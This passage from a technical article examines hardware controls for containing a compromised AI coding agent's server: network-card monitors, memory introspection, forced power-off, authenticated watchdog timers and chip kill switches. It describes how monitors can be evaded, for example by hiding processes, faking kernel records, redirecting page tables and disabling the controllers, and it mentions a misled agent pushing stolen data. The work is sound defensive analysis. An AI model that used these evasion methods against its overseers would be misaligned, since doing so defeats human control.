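The card can block only the traffic it controls. In NVIDIA's largest systems, WWT explains, graphics processors in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, a direct connection that bypasses the card. Traffic on InfiniBand, a separate network for training large models, also bypasses the card, although Argus can still gather some information about that traffic from the host's memory. A newer NVIDIA design called BlueField Astra narrows this gap by having the BlueField-4 card configure the server's other network cards without involving the host's operating system. NVIDIA says this gives the card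 control of all the server's network traffic "for the first time".

An ordinary company server can have simpler gaps, such as a second network port that somebody connected for convenience. Before relying on the card, the company should set it to block everything and then try to reach the network from the server.

Vault can refuse a file request even if the host's kernel is compromised, but its policies depend on which program made the request. It gets that information from Argus, which works it out from records that the kernel keeps. A compromised kernel might therefore make a request appear to come from an approved program. Rules that ignore the program, such as a ban on reading certain files from this server, do not have this problem.

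Separate hardware also enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one, so Tower, like OpenShell, could let a misled coding agent push stolen data to its usual repository. *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, an article on the German technology site Hardwareluxx, calls it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour, since that depends on the company's policies and on whether a problem is recognised as a problem. An attacker who can change the policies does not have to attack the card, so the service that distributes the policies needs at least as much protection as the card.

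### Reading memory that an attacker controls

The idea behind Argus is more than 20 years old. *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) used a separate processor on an add-in card to read the memory of a Linux host directly. The card hashed the kernel's code and checked the tables that direct requests to it, then reported to another machine over its own connection. The host needed no extra software. Copilot detected all 12 rootkits tested, each within 30 seconds of installation, and slowed the host by less than 1%.

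Copilot's task was fairly easy because a kernel's code should stay the same while it runs, so one reference hash is enough. But the kernel's data changes constantly, and the card has to interpret it to find out which programs are running. Raw memory is only a long row of numbers, so Argus uses a map of the host's kernel that gives the location and layout of each kind of record. The map has to match the kernel's version. Argus tries to generate it automatically, but if it finds no matching map after a kernel update, it cannot inspect the host until somebody supplies one.

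Even with the right map, the attacker may have arranged the records. Linux links its process records into a chain, in which each record holds the address of the next. In this simplified example, the chain has three records:

| Address | Program | Address of the next record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Test runner | 340 |
| 340 | Attacker's program | 220 |
| 220 | Database client | 100 |

If the attacker changes the first record so that it gives 220 as the next address, a monitor that follows the chain will never reach the program at 340. The program can still run, because the kernel uses another list to share out processor time. A monitor can catch this by comparing the two lists, an approach that Petroni and colleagues developed in 2006 in a follow-up to Copilot. Argus has its own alert for hidden processes.

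Comparing lists makes hiding harder but not impossible. An attacker can put harmful code inside an approved program or inside the kernel, where it needs no process record. They can also leave convincing records in the places the map describes while the kernel uses different records. *SoK: Introspections on Trust and the Semantic Gap* (Jain, Baig and colleagues, 2014) describes the engineering problem of decoding an uncompromised kernel's memory as largely solved, but the problem of a kernel that arranges its memory to deceive the monitor as still open.

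Another disadvantage of the card is that, unlike a hypervisor, it can't read the processor register that holds the location of the current address-translation tables in memory. *ATRA* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2014) showed that an attacker can exploit this by making the kernel use a copy of its records somewhere else, while the monitor keeps inspecting the old location, where everything still looks normal.

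The host can also affect whether the card can read memory. In modern servers, a unit called the IOMMU controls which parts of memory each device can access, and the host's kernel normally configures it. NVIDIA's installation instructions for Argus include a host setting for this unit. A compromised kernel might therefore be able to stop the card from reading memory. The company should treat a sudden loss of memory access as a failed check, just like missing attestation evidence.

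An alert from Argus is therefore stronger evidence than a clean scan, as with monitors on the host. The card's network controls, however, work regardless of what the host's memory contains. If the card allows connections only to a short list of destinations, it blocks the attacker's connections to any others. The company gets the most from the card by keeping that list short and using memory inspection to catch some of the attacks the list does not stop.

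### Cutting the power

The company can end the processes on a compromised host by switching off the server without relying on its operating system. Most servers have a management controller, a small computer on the circuit board with its own network connection. It keeps running while the server is off and can control the server's power.

Redfish, the industry standard for sending commands to these controllers, supports both graceful and forced shutdowns. A graceful shutdown sends the operating system a request to close its programs, but a compromised kernel can ignore that request. A forced shutdown cuts the power. The access service could send the forced shutdown command right after it revokes the coding agent's credentials, and everything running on the server would stop, including programs that the kernel had hidden.

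A forced shutdown also ends every other job on the server, and it can damage files that a program was writing. It erases memory, which removes any decryption keys stored there but also destroys evidence that investigators may want. Some servers turn themselves back on after losing power, so the company has to disable that feature or withhold credentials until the server passes a new integrity check.

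Management controllers have their own security problems. Many accept commands from the host without a password, so an attacker who controls the kernel may be able to change the controller's settings. AMI's MegaRAC, the management software in many companies' servers, had a flaw that let an outsider get past the login. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers had exploited. An attacker with access to the controllers could switch off a whole fleet or block the order to switch off one server. The company should turn off commands from the host where it can, and put the controllers on a separate network that the agents' servers cannot reach.

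### Timers that need a remote signature

The order to cut the power still has to reach the management controller. An authenticated watchdog timer removes that requirement by resetting the machine unless a remote party keeps granting it more time.

Ordinary watchdog timers are common in machines that have to run unattended. Software restarts the timer's countdown every few seconds, and if the software crashes, the countdown runs out and the timer resets the machine. These timers don't protect against an attacker, because a compromised kernel can still restart the countdown.

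Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019) introduced the authenticated version in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*. They wanted the owner of thousands of small connected devices to be able to recover all of them without sending out technicians, even if attackers controlled the operating system on every one. Applied to the coding agent's server, it would work like this:

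1. The timer creates a nonce, and the server's software carries it to a ticket service on another machine.
2. The ticket service checks the server's latest integrity verdict. If the verdict is a PASS, it signs a ticket that contains the nonce and grants, say, 120 seconds.
3. The server's software carries the ticket back to the timer.
4. The timer checks the signature and the nonce, then sets its countdown to 120 seconds.
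5. If the countdown reaches zero, the timer resets the server.

An attacker who controls the kernel can block the messages, but the timer then runs out. They cannot forge a ticket without the service's key, and they cannot save old tickets because each one works only with the current nonce. The timer has its own clock, so setting the server's clock back does not affect it.

If the server gets a new ticket every 60 seconds, the timer has between 60 and 120 seconds left when a check fails, so the reset comes 90 seconds later on average and 120 seconds later at most. Shorter-lived tickets would bring the reset sooner, but a shorter outage could then stop the whole fleet, as with a dead man's switch.

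A reset alone may not remove the attacker, who could have altered files that the server loads when it starts. Xu and colleagues built a system in which a small piece of protected code runs before the ordinary software and can install a clean version that the owner has approved. They implemented it on three small computers, ranging from a board that can run Linux to a simple microcontroller, and found that it generally slowed them very little. These devices were much simpler than a server in a data centre. On a server, the timer could perhaps be part of the management controller, but it would then share that controller's weaknesses.

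### Chip operating licences and Ho's proposal

Some researchers want to build a similar mechanism into the chips that run AI models. Under an operating licence, a chip works only while it holds a valid authorisation from a regulator or another outside party. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a version that chip makers could deliver as a firmware update. The chip would check a signed licence and disable itself when the licence ran out. Somebody could carry the licence to the data centre on a storage device, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

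Petrie acknowledged that an owner could physically attack the chip to escape the control. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie therefore proposed putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit would check the licence independently, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them to get a working chip.

These proposals aim mainly to enforce export controls and prevent dangerous uses of large numbers of chips. A licence could not stop anything smaller than a whole chip. A chip that runs a large model may serve many customers at once, and it has no information about which request came from the coding agent. A regulator could refuse to renew licences for a data centre that failed its integrity checks, but this would probably take far longer than revoking a token, because licences meant for delivery by hand would have to last for days or weeks.

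NVIDIA has opposed mandatory controls of this kind. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a kill switch built into a chip would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Sentry is consistent with that position, since the server's owner installs it and writes its policies. Reber's objection is serious for licences, because anyone who stole the signing key or disabled the licensing service could affect every chip that relied on it. The company's own ticket service carries the same risk on a smaller scale.

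At the AI Infra Summit in September 2025, Richard Ho, the head of hardware at OpenAI, called for real-time kill switches in the hardware of the clusters that run AI models, and for sensors in the chips to detect abnormal behaviour. He described the models as "devious" and said that much of today's safety work is in software and assumes that the hardware beneath it is secure and that people can switch that hardware off.

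This was a call for action in a talk rather than a detailed design. A switch for a cluster, which may contain thousands of chips, would suit an emergency in which a company had lost control of a model, but it would be far too broad for one failed integrity check on the coding agent's server. Stopping the cluster would interrupt everyone using it. It would also leave the agent's repository token valid, as would an order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.
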